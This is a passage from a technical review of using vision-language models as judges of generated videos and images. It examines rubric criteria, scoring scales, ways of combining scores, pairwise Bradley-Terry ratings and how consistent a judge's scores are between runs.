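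Inbasekar and colleagues use the longest list, with 16 criteria and ten questions for each, up to 160 questions per video. They tested whether they needed so many by drawing smaller random sets from the ten and ranking the six generators again. Even with one question per criterion, the ranking matched the ten-question ranking in every draw. But each generator's score was still an average of about 800 answers (50 prompts times 16 criteria), so this test shows little about how many questions a single clip needs. The test also compares the judge's rankings only with each other.

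They keep ten questions partly because the variation in scores fell about 23-fold between one question and seven. Most of that drop comes from how they ran the test. They drew the smaller sets from the same ten questions, so the variation has to reach zero at ten. With independent new questions each time, it would fall about sevenfold, which is still useful.

When Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights for the 16 criteria to the human votes, five criteria received a weight of zero and so didn't help predict what people preferred. These included scene consistency, object permanence and human fidelity. The zero weights don't show that viewers are indifferent to flaws such as extra fingers, because the instructions told voters to judge faithfulness to the prompt over visual polish and to put the core action ahead of the background. Weights fitted to a continuity supervisor's votes would probably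 be very different.

Narrow criteria are therefore useful mostly because they show where a fault is. There is little evidence that they make the overall score more accurate.

### Shared criteria or questions for each clip

Inbasekar and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash to write new questions for every video prompt. The model receives the prompt and a one-line definition of each criterion, such as whether gravity, friction and collisions look realistic. It then writes ten questions per criterion, each with its own scale from 1 to 5, covering expected events, likely failures, signs of success and subtle inconsistencies. Criteria that don't apply are left out, so a prompt with no people gets no questions on human anatomy. For a prompt about a dragon lord, the questions include whether the flames move as his body displaces the air and whether his sword cuts through the floor instead of hitting it.

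The judge then answers all ten questions on a criterion in one request. It does not receive the original video prompt, because the questions already contain the relevant parts. This makes it easy to check what the judge had to consider, but a detail left out of the questions will probably not affect the score. If no question about the woman's clip covers the house, the missing window may not lower the score.

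Some videos can hardly be judged without criteria written for the specific prompt. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong et al., 2026) includes scenarios in which someone uses a tool that cannot do the job, and the correct video shows the attempt failing. Under a general criterion such as "the person completes the task", a video of someone neatly slicing bread with a rubber ball would get full marks. *TAILOR* therefore uses a separate checklist for each prompt that includes the expected outcome.

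Automatically written questions can also be wrong. In one of Inbasekar and colleagues' prompts, a rider's galloping horse slides to a halt. One published question is about whether her upper body lurches forward naturally, but the published scoring guide for the same clip gives the top score only for a realistic lean backwards. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Veo's version last of the six on this criterion, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked it first. Inbasekar and colleagues treat the case as a hallucination by the judge, but the contradictory criteria could have contributed. Li and colleagues had people review their checklists and correct unclear or inconsistent items, which is slow for a benchmark with 400 scenarios but should catch a contradiction like this one.

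Questions written for each clip also make scores harder to compare between clips. When Inbasekar and colleagues replaced their detailed video prompts with the shorter originals and wrote new questions to match, the average score rose from 4.05 to 4.16. The generators kept the same order, but the same score represents different levels of performance on easy and hard prompts.

Direct evidence that such questions improve judging is limited. *VideoJudge* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write a rubric for each item before scoring it, and it did substantially better than untrained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training alone could explain much of that improvement, and the task was judging answers about videos, not the videos themselves. *VideoJudge* also had a language model compare the rubrics, and it preferred the small model's rubrics to GPT-4o-mini's 92.7% of the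 time, but a rubric can read well without producing accurate scores.

*Vision2Code* tests the effect of the rubric more directly than Inbasekar and colleagues do. It keeps the judge, the images and the output format the same and changes only the rubric, from four general categories to criteria written for each dataset. Inbasekar and colleagues compared their method with VBench, so the whole method changed, not just the criteria.

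*GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators can imitate app screens, compromises by using the same five criteria throughout but rewriting their descriptions for each type of task. The worked prompt above is similar, because its four criteria and score levels could stay nearly the same for any clip of a person and an animal while the expected changes vary. This seems a reasonable default for continuity, because the same kinds of fault recur from clip to clip. For physics or unusual actions, the criteria have to be more specific.

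### Fitting the criteria to the judge

All of these designs assume that the judge can apply the criteria it receives. JudgeFit, a method by Cao and colleagues, instead looks for criteria that a particular judge can apply to physical errors in generated videos. They chose the criteria using 200 videos from VideoPhy-2, a collection in which people had rated physical plausibility from 1 to 5, and tested them on another 100.

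In the first stage, the judge describes in its own words the physics errors it finds in the 200 videos. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then groups these descriptions into about four named criteria. Any type of error the judge doesn't describe gets no criterion at this stage.

In the second stage, the judge rates the severity of the error on each criterion from 0 to 5 for every video. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores. A ridge regression (a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights) then predicts the human rating from those averages. The program fits the regression on different portions of the videos to see which criteria are useful and stable. Each type of problem found this way has a standard repair.

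| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Scores have almost no correlation with human ratings (below 0.10 in either direction) | Drop the criterion |
| The criterion's weight keeps switching between positive and negative | Redefine it |
| Two criteria rank the videos almost identically (correlation above 0.6) | Merge them |
| Badly predicted videos share an error that no criterion covers | Add a criterion or split a broad one |

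In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has access to the human ratings, proposes two revisions. The judge scores all 200 videos again under each revision, without access to those ratings. The program keeps the better revision only if it improves a measure that rewards both agreement with the human ratings and criteria that capture more than one overall impression. The process stops when neither revision improves this measure, or after three rounds.

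A judge that never detects missing buttons would not generate a criterion for clothing details. The editing model could add one based on people's low ratings of clips with missing buttons, but the criterion would be kept only if the judge could then score it usefully.

Cao and colleagues tested 16 judges. For comparison, each judge also scored the videos under four fixed physics domains from an earlier benchmark, with the same kind of regression. The figures below are Spearman correlations with human ratings on the 100 test videos.

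| Judge | Fixed criteria | After first stage | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 0.346 | 0.372 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.383 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.116 | 0.132 | 0.138 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.239 | 0.274 | 0.315 |

Refined criteria beat the fixed ones for all 16 judges and raised the mean correlation by about 32%, to 0.315, which is still weak. Many of the individual gains could be noise, because a correlation measured on 100 videos has a standard error of about 0.1. The consistent improvement across judges is more persuasive, although they shared the same test videos, so their results are not independent.

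The larger doubt is whether the criteria need to differ between judges. The refined sets averaged four criteria, the same number as the fixed set, so the gain did not come from having more of them. It may have come from their content, because the refined criteria describe specific errors and draw on 200 human ratings, while the fixed ones are broad domains not adapted to these videos. Cao and colleagues did not test one shared set refined on the same ratings, which might have done just as well. There is some reason to think so, because the judges' criteria overlapped. Of the 24 physical concepts Cao and colleagues identified, 21 appeared in the criteria of at least three judges, and momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appeared in those of 15 of the 16.

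Without a common rubric, judges' scores on individual criteria are no longer comparable, though their overall scores are, because the regression puts those on the human scale. If one judge has a criterion for collisions and another combines collisions with gravity, there is no direct way to check whether they agree about a ball bouncing off a wall. It is also harder to tell a generator's developers which fault to fix, because the list of faults changes with the judge.

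Fitted criteria can also hide a judge's weaknesses. Buoyancy and surface tension each appeared in the criteria of only 2 of the 16 judges. Dropping a criterion that a judge cannot score makes its total score more accurate, but anyone who trains a generator on that score will get little warning if the generator starts to get buoyancy wrong. A shared rubric would at least keep buoyancy as a criterion, and a poor correlation with human ratings would show that another judge or a person needs to score it.

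## Turning answers into a score

Cao and colleagues turn a judge's answers into a score using a regression, which requires a few hundred human ratings. Most systems use a scoring rule fixed in advance. Their designers choose an answer scale, a formula for combining the criteria, and whether the judge must explain itself first. Any of these choices can change which of two clips scores higher.

### Yes or no, 1 to 5, 0 to 10

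Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to check. "Does the house have the same number of windows in both frames?" has one right answer, which anyone can find by looking at the frames. But the answer is "no" whether one window is missing or all three are. A checklist recovers some detail by counting, since ten questions allow eleven totals, but it counts a missing button the same as a missing dog unless someone adds weights. Inbasekar and colleagues rejected yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes", which pushes most totals towards the maximum and makes the generators hard to tell apart.

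A scale from 1 to 5 lets the judge rate how serious a fault is, and five levels are few enough for a rubric to describe each one. The scale fails when the judge uses only part of it. If every clip gets a 4 or a 5, the scores separate only two levels, as a yes-or-no question would.

A scale from 0 to 10 allows finer grades, but few rubrics describe eleven levels, so the judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. Ku and colleagues chose this scale for VIEScore to fit their human ratings. Three people had each rated an image 0, 0.5 or 1, so the average could take seven values. *VIEScore2* (2026) keeps the 0 to 10 scale and can also have the judge mark defects on a grid laid over the image, which shows a person where to look.

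In *MJ-BENCH*, the broadest direct test on images, Chen and colleagues had 15 VLMs use six different scales to judge which of two generated images better matched a prompt. The 2024 figures are percentages of correct choices. Many are below 50, partly because a tie counted as a mistake.

| Scale | GPT-4o | Gemini Ultra | Claude 3 Opus | InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
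| 0–1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 33.0 | 30.3 |
| 0–5 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 45.5 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| 0–10 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| 0–100 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| 5 verbal levels | 56.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 35.6 |
| 10 verbal levels | 60.3 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges do best with a 0–10 scale or five verbal levels. The case for 0–10 depends heavily on InternVL. Its score of 75.8 matches the figure they report for a run in which the correct image always came first, and it scored 34.8 when the order was reversed. Without InternVL, the lead of 0–10 over 0–5 shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.2. No scale was best for every judge, and GPT-4o did about equally well with all four numerical ranges.

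For video, *LH-Bench* (2026) compared a three-level scoring scale with a five-level one, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to score explanatory videos that coding agents made by writing programs. The three agents ranked in the same order on both scales, but the five-level scale produced 49% fewer ties. It also separated the agents better, because the confidence intervals narrowed by 26% to 38% while the gap between the best and worst agents shrank only slightly (from 0.147 to 0.134 on a scale of 0 to 1). Agreement with experts' choices between pairs of videos rose from 46.5% to 52.0%, which is still low.

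No published test seems to compare five levels with ten on generated image sequences. For text answers, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores of six language models with those of 12 people. Agreement, on a measure where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 with a 0–5 scale, 0.805 with 0–10 and 0.840 with 0–100. This is weak evidence against using ten levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale, so the test varied the range of numbers and not the number of levels. The people also changed scales along with the models, and they agreed with each other least on 0–10, where the models agreed with each other most. The human ratings may therefore account for part of the drop.

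Scores don't convert reliably from one scale to another, so a model that gives an item 4 out of 5 may not give it 8 out of 10. This matters when comparing benchmarks that use different scales. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales, and the scores were rescaled to a common range, agreement between scales was about 0.95 for judging toxicity but only about 0.74 for open-ended answers.

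A five-level scale with a description of each level is a reasonable default for scoring continuity, mainly because someone can write the descriptions and check whether the judge followed them. There is little evidence that it produces more accurate scores than a ten-level scale.

### Whether to ask for reasons first

VIEScore requires a rationale before the score, so that people can inspect how the judge reached it. When worked examples made the scores worse, Ku and colleagues read the rationales and found that the judges were confusing the example images with the image to be scored.

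Inbasekar and colleagues avoid step-by-step reasoning, citing length bias, but still collect a justification for each score so that it can be checked later. Their objection is hard to follow, because length bias usually means that a judge prefers longer written answers, and here the judge is scoring videos. They may mean that long reasoning distorts the judge's score, but they don't test this.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, compared three answer formats by asking judges which of two edited images better preserved the parts that the edit should have left alone. The judge gave only a winner, a winner followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a winner, and each format had five differently worded prompts. The format made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, became significantly less accurate when the reasons came first. Jiang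 and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of text draws the model's attention away from the images.

Putting the reasons last avoided that loss, but a model writes its answer from left to right, so reasons that follow a verdict cannot have influenced it and may be a plausible defence of a guess. Writing them also roughly tripled the time Qwen took to judge 890 pairs, from 134 to 412 seconds.

Cao and colleagues tested a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings of physical plausibility, first without thinking and then with it.

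| Judge | Fixed criteria | Criteria refined for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.293 → 0.346 | 0.429 → 0.484 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.261 → 0.310 | 0.308 → 0.422 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 0.317 → 0.247 | 0.330 → 0.406 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 0.294 → 0.234 | 0.319 → 0.291 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.116 → 0.037 | 0.138 → 0.163 |

With refined criteria, thinking helped four of the five models (Cao and colleagues call them families, although two are MiMo models) and hurt MiMo-v2-Omni. But JudgeFit refined the criteria separately for the thinking and non-thinking versions, so those figures mix the effect of thinking with the effect of different criteria. With fixed criteria, which give a cleaner comparison, thinking helped only two of the five. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise with 100 test videos. A sixth model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, never finished the videos used to build the criteria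 because its reasoning ran on endlessly.

There is no good reason to assume that reasoning improves a judge's scores. As a compromise, the worked prompt for the woman and her dog asks for a short description of each image before the score. This gives a person something to check without having the judge write at length. With a small judge model, it would be wise to also score the same clips without descriptions and compare both sets of scores with human ratings.

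### Combining the criteria

Suppose a judge gives each of three clips four scores, one each for the woman, her coat, the dog and the house. In clip A, the woman, her coat and the dog are perfect, but the house has changed into a different one. The geometric mean of a clip's scores is the fourth root of their product.

| Clip | Woman | Clothing | Dog | Background | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
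|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Clip A ties for first on the mean, ranks second on the geometric mean and ranks last on the minimum. A continuity supervisor would want the minimum, because the clip is unusable even if the dog looks good.

The mean can hide a serious fault, especially in a long rubric. Inbasekar and colleagues average up to 160 answers for each clip. When a clip has 160 answers, lowering one of them from 5 to 1 reduces its score by 0.025.

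The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistake by the judge can decide the result. Suppose every criterion deserves a 4, but the judge mistakenly gives a 2 one time in ten, independently for each criterion. The minimum is wrong 34% of the time with four criteria and 81% of the time with 16, while the mean is 3.8 on average in both cases. A system that uses the minimum therefore needs few criteria and a judge that is accurate on all of them.

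VIEScore combines the minimum with the geometric mean:

O = √(min(α₁, …, αᵢ) × min(β₁, …, βⱼ))

The α scores measure how well the image meets its conditions, and the β scores measure how real it looks. The overall score is the geometric mean of the lowest α score and the lowest β score. Suppose an image that should combine two given objects gets 8 for matching the prompt, 9 for the first object, 3 for the second, 7 for naturalness and 6 for lack of distortion. Its overall score is √(3 × 6) = 4.2, while the mean of the five scores is 6.6. A single zero makes the overall score zero. Ku and colleagues chose the minimum to stress that an image must meet every criterion. The human ratings they compared it with also used a geometric mean of the two aspects, so part of the agreement on overall scores may come from the shared formula.

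VGI-Bench (He et al.) multiplies a completeness score by a rubric score. The completeness score depends on whether the video finished its task, partly finished it or failed. The rubric score is the average score across a checklist of rules. Each rule scores 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of times the video broke it, so one violation gives 0.5, two give 0.33 and three give 0.25.

Multiplying the rubric score by the completeness score prevents a generator from scoring well with a sequence in which nothing happens. If the toy car never moves, the sequence breaks no rules and gets a rubric score of 1, but its completeness score is 0. Averaging the two scores would give 0.5, while multiplying them gives 0.

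The product penalizes cheating less. Suppose a checklist has four rules and the car reaches the exit by driving through one wall. Its rubric score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, and with full marks for completeness its final score is also 0.875, even though driving through a wall defeats the purpose of a maze. The fault has little effect because the rubric score averages it with the other three rules before the multiplication. He and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which counts a video only if both scores are perfect.

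### From comparisons to ratings

Pairwise comparison avoids the answer scale, because the judge only picks the better of two clips. A list of wins still has to become a ranking, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each generator i a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one generator is three times as strong as another, it should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons. A program searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed wins most likely. It has to estimate all the strengths together, because a result between two generators also affects the estimates for the others. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should be nine times as strong as C and beat it 90% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly, and the program's best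 fit is a compromise between them.

WorldJen converts strengths into ratings with

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(pᵢ / p̄)

where p̄ is the geometric mean of all the strengths. A generator that wins 75% of its comparisons with another therefore leads it by 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and a 91% chance of winning.

The judge in WorldJen scores each video separately. Inbasekar and colleagues average its scores for each video, and the generator with the higher average wins that prompt. With 50 prompts and 15 pairs of generators, this makes 750 matchups. Each matchup compares videos made from the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't count against either generator. But a win of 4.31 to 4.30 counts as much as a win of 4.9 to 2.1, and any weakness in the original scores also affects the matchup results.

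#### What comparison gains

A judge that scores every clip one point too high will still pick the right winner, because the extra point cancels. Real judges are rarely off by a constant amount. *InteracVid* (2026) compared human and VLM ratings of the same generated videos and found that the VLM scored the worst videos lower than people did and the best ones higher. Videos made from ideal captions led those from automatically planned captions by 0.38 to 0.43 points in the human ratings and by 0.63 to 1.14 in the VLM's. Stretching the scale this way exaggerates the gap but doesn't change the winner. An error that depends on the clip, such as extra credit for attractive lighting, does not cancel and can change the winner.

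Jiang and colleagues tested four VLMs on edited images and found that pairwise choices between two images agreed with people substantially more often than pointwise scores, which rate each image separately. This held for instruction following, visual quality and visual consistency. The test somewhat favours pairwise comparison, because the human labels were also choices between two images and pointwise scores can tie. It also covers only single edits, and the small judges that Ianaro and colleagues tested on image sequences were poor at choosing between two sequences.

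#### What it costs

Ratings show only how generators compare with one another, so the best of six bad generators will still get a rating above 1500. *HEROFRAME-BENCH* (Kang, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for film stills. Its judge, GPT-5.6-sol, compares each new still with a fixed, ranked set from the same film, and the still's place in that set becomes its score. A video benchmark could similarly keep a fixed set of reference clips, including some bad ones.

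The number of calls needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of generators. Scoring 16 generators on 1,200 prompts takes 19,200 pointwise calls for each criterion, but comparing every pair takes 144,000. Adding another generator later takes up to 19,200 comparisons instead of 1,200 scores. Kang and colleagues show each pair twice, with the images swapped, to guard against a preference for one position, which doubles the number of calls.

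Ties are a harder problem. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and three VLM judges compare pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while most judges did so for only 5. When people did choose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges were therefore fairly good at picking a winner but poor at recognising ties. If they chose at random in tied pairs, the extra wins would roughly cancel out. But if they favoured an irrelevant feature, such as brightness, a generator with brighter images would score higher even where people judged the images about equal.

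Swapping the images can reveal some of these cases. Kang and colleagues treat a pair as unresolved when their judge picks a different image after the swap, and they give each image one win, which works like a tie. A judge that consistently prefers the brighter image would pass this check.

### PVC-Judge, trained to compare consistency

Jiang and colleagues also trained a judge, PVC-Judge, for pairwise comparison. It receives an original image, an editing instruction and two edited versions, and picks the version that better preserves everything outside the requested edit. They built it on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and trained it on about 128,000 image pairs.

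Software, not people, labeled the training pairs. For local edits, a program located the area that the instruction was meant to change and measured how much the rest of the image had changed. Inside the edited area, it measured only what should have stayed the same, such as a person's face when the edit changed the pose. It then paired versions from the top 30% with versions from the bottom 30%, and discarded a pair if different measures gave different winners. For edits that affect the whole image, such as a new background, Gemini 3 Pro chose the winner.

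Experts did label the test set, VCReward-Bench, which has about 3,500 pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge (2026) | Accuracy, all tasks | Changing a subject's pose or action | Changing the camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| PVC-Judge | 81.8% | 84.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.9% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, untrained | 73.1% | 72.9% | 76.6% |

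Training raised the average by almost nine points and improved 20 of the 21 tasks, while portrait beautification fell slightly. On poses and actions, PVC-Judge was almost as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro. This is encouraging for video, because a frame pair also shows a subject that should move against a background that should stay the same. However, PVC-Judge fell further behind when the camera moved.

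The test set leaves out two difficult kinds of pair. The experts could answer "both good" or "both bad", but Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear winner on consistency, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether a judge recognises a tie. They also dropped pairs in which the more consistent image was worse on following the instruction, visual quality or overall preference. A judge that simply picks the better-looking image is therefore never marked wrong for doing so.

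PVC-Judge could compare two videos that start from the same picture by treating that picture as the original and a later frame from each video as the two edits. Nobody appears to have tested this. Videos that start from different pictures have no common original to be compared with.

A consistency score should be paired with a score for following instructions. When Jiang and colleagues rated 16 image editors, GLM-Image had the highest rating for consistency (1,109) and the lowest for following instructions (787), because it often left the image almost unchanged. Similarly, a video generator asked to show a woman bending down to a dog could score well on consistency with a clip in which she never bends down.

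## Whether the same judge repeats its scores

Run-to-run consistency is how closely a judge's scores match when it scores the same input more than once. If a judge scores a sequence showing a house with a missing window as 2 and then as 4, with the same frames and prompt, no formula for combining the scores can show which one to trust.

The same judge can give the same image sequence different scores for three reasons. The model may choose its answer partly at random. Someone may have changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the layout of the frames. Or the company that hosts the model may have updated it without telling anyone.

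### Random sampling and temperature 0

A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, when scoring the background, the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1. Two runs match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they disagree more often than they agree.

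A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the probability of "4" rises to 0.78, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

The judge now gives a 4 every time, but that score is still wrong if the right one is 2. Temperature 0 also loses some information. Over many runs at temperature 1, this clip would average 4.2, while a clip with probabilities of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "3" would average 3.6. At temperature 0, both get a 4.

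Inbasekar and colleagues ran Gemma 4, an open-weight judge with 31 billion parameters, at temperature 0 on their own hardware, which made its scores fully repeatable. Its ranking of the six generators had a correlation of only 0.771 with the human ranking. Gemini 3 Flash, sampling at temperature 1, had matched that ranking exactly. (With a hosted model, a little variation can remain even at temperature 0, because rounding may depend on which other requests the server is handling.)

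### Two full runs with Gemini 3 Flash

Inbasekar and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash score all 300 videos a second time, with the same model version, questions and settings. This produced 4,710 matched scores, each the average of ten answers for one criterion of one video. The two runs had a correlation of 0.756, and the mean absolute difference between them was 0.44 on the 1 to 5 scale. Their overall averages were almost identical, at 4.104 and 4.109.

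| Generator | Average, run 1 | Average, run 2 | Rating, run 1 | Rating, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 4.320 | 4.325 | 1652.4 | 1640.0 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 4.275 | 4.279 | 1627.9 | 1596.1 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 4.074 | 4.084 | 1509.0 | 1520.4 |
| LTX-2 | 4.110 | 4.078 | 1503.8 | 1438.5 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 4.016 | 4.001 | 1432.7 | 1467.7 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 3.831 | 3.884 | 1274.2 | 1337.2 |

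Between the runs, LTX-2 swapped places with Wan v2.2 in the ranking by average score and with Hunyuan in the ranking by Bradley-Terry rating. People could not clearly separate these three generators either, so the swaps matter little. But the judge's perfect match with people was partly luck, because the ratings from the second run match people on only 14 of the 15 pairs.

### How much noise is in one score

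Suppose each score is a stable value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two runs contains two such errors, so its variance is 2σ². The root-mean-square difference between the runs was 0.67, which gives σ = 0.67/√2 ≈ 0.47.

So a clip that scores 4.2 on one criterion is not clearly better than one that scores 3.6. If the errors are normally distributed, two scores for the same clip will differ by more than 0.6 points over a third of the time, and by more than 1.3 points about one time in 20.

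The errors probably don't follow a normal curve, though. With a root-mean-square difference of 0.67, a normal curve would give a mean absolute difference of 0.53, but the actual figure was 0.44. This suggests that most scores hardly changed while a minority changed a lot. It would therefore be sensible to score every clip twice and send those with large differences to a person.

A judge that gives only one answer per criterion, like the one in the worked prompt for the woman and her dog, may be noisier. If the ten answers behind each of these scores had independent errors, the noise in a single answer would be 0.47 × √10, or about 1.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash gave all ten answers in one request, so their errors are probably correlated, and the noise in a single answer is likely between 0.47 and 1.5 points.

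Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n.

| Runs averaged | Noise in the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Averaging repeated scores does not reduce bias. If the judge usually overlooks the missing window and gives the background about 4, while a continuity supervisor would give it 2, the average of five runs will be about 4.0, give or take 0.2. That average varies less than a single score but is still about two points too high.

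Repeated runs are also expensive. One run of this benchmark takes about 4,700 requests, so five would take more than 23,000. If the goal is only to rank generators, the money is usually better spent on more video prompts, which average out the judge's noise as reruns do and also reduce the risk that the chosen prompts happen to suit one generator.

### Why the averages hold still

Each generator's average covers about 785 scores. If their errors are independent, averaging reduces the noise from 0.47 to 0.47/√785, or about 0.017, and the averages from two runs should typically differ by about 0.024. The six differences in the table have a root mean square of 0.026, which is close to that prediction. Averages this stable are therefore expected even when individual scores have noise of 0.47, so they are not evidence that the individual scores are precise.

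The Bradley-Terry ratings moved more than the average scores. LTX-2 lost 65 points although its average fell by only 0.032. Each video's score is an average over at most 16 criteria, so it has noise of about 0.12, and the difference between two videos' scores has noise of about 0.17. When two scores are closer than that, a second run can easily reverse the winner, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The gap between Kling and the best of the middle group shrank from 119 points to 76, and the gap between the middle group and Wan 2.1 from 159 to 101. The three groups kept the same order in both runs.

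### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the items being scored, with the rest coming from disagreement between runs. Inbasekar and colleagues report a version called ICC(3,1), which describes the reliability of a single run. For two runs, x and y, it is

ICC(3,1) = 2 cov(x, y) / (sₓ² + sᵧ²)

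where cov is the covariance and sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations of the two runs. The ordinary Pearson correlation, r, is cov(x, y) / (sₓsᵧ).

Suppose a judge gives three clips 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 1, 3 and 5 in the next. The correlation is 1, because the scores fall on a straight line. The ICC is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances, which is (2 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.8. The ICC is lower than the correlation because the second run spread the scores out more. This version of the ICC ignores constant shifts, so it would still be 1 if the second run had scored every clip one point higher than the first.

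The reported ICC of 0.870 cannot be right if the correlation between the two runs is 0.756. When the correlation r is positive, ICC(3,1) is at most r, because (sₓ − sᵧ)² is never negative and so sₓ² + sᵧ² is at least 2sₓsᵧ.

The reported 0.870 is also too high to be the related version of the ICC that describes the reliability of the two runs averaged together. That version equals 2 × ICC / (1 + ICC), which is 0.861 for an ICC of 0.756. Perhaps the 0.870 comes from scores grouped in some other way. The correction matters because Inbasekar and colleagues compare the figure with a conventional threshold of 0.75 for good reliability, which 0.870 exceeds comfortably but 0.756 barely exceeds.

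Even 0.756 somewhat overstates the judge's consistency, because it pools 16 criteria with very different averages. Colour harmony averaged 4.74 in the first run and physical mechanics 3.07. A judge that reliably scores colour above physics will look consistent even if it cannot reliably tell one clip's physics from another's. Removing the differences between the criteria's averages lowers the figure to roughly 0.66.

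### Why a t-test does not show reliability

Inbasekar and colleagues also ran paired t-tests to check whether the average score changed between runs. The change was not significant at the 5% level for 14 of the 16 criteria, or at the 1% level for any of the six generators. They treat this as a sign that the judge is reliable.

But a judge can pass the t-test even when its scores are useless. Suppose it gives four clips 5, 1, 5 and 1 on the first run and 1, 5, 1 and 5 on the second. Every score has moved by four points, and the clips rated best are now rated worst. The average is 3 both times, so the t-test shows no difference.

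Noise even makes the t-test easier to pass. The t statistic is the average difference between runs divided by its standard error, which grows as the individual differences become more scattered. With the same small shift in the average, an erratic judge is therefore less likely to fail than a steady one. The test can detect that a judge has become stricter between runs, but measuring consistency requires comparing the individual scores.

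### Disagreement within one run

The ten answers behind each score can also disagree. Inbasekar and colleagues found that the variance of these answers exceeded 1.5 for 54.2% of videos on semantic adherence (whether the video follows its prompt) and 52.8% on physical mechanics, but only 6.0% on colour harmony. They attribute most of this disagreement to the questions, which ask about different things. For example, a video of a dragon lord can have excellent flames but show a sword passing through the floor.

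To find real self-contradiction, they looked for variances above 4. They found them in 43 of 4,716 cases (0.9%) and conclude that self-contradiction is rare. The threshold is too high to support this. If nine answers are 5 and one is 1, the variance is 1.6, and with two 1s it is 2.8. The variance exceeds 4 only when the answers split almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, so a judge could contradict itself on one or two questions about every video and never be counted. Some of the 43 cases may also be fair verdicts on videos with half of the details badly wrong.

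### Repeated judgments of single images

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's choice between two images changes when the comparison is repeated. Ten scenes, each processed in seven ways, gave 210 pairs of images. Six judges compared each pair three times at temperature 1, choosing the image with more contrast, the more colourful image and the better image overall. The figures are the percentages of choices that changed between runs.

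| Judge (2026) | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Grok-4.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 17.8 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

The figures in the table appear to be averages over the three possible pairs of runs. If so, they understate the share of image pairs on which the judge changed its answer at least once. When a judge gives two "A" answers and one "B", its choice differs in two of the three comparisons, so that share is one and a half times the figure in the table, or 26.7% for InternVL on contrast.

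Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge on all three questions, but its ranking of the seven processing methods on image contrast had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human ranking, compared with 0.86 for Qwen's. Neither figure is precise with only seven methods, but they illustrate Mehmood and colleagues' point that a consistent judge may still disagree with people. For example, a judge that always answered "A" would repeat every choice if the images stayed in the same order.

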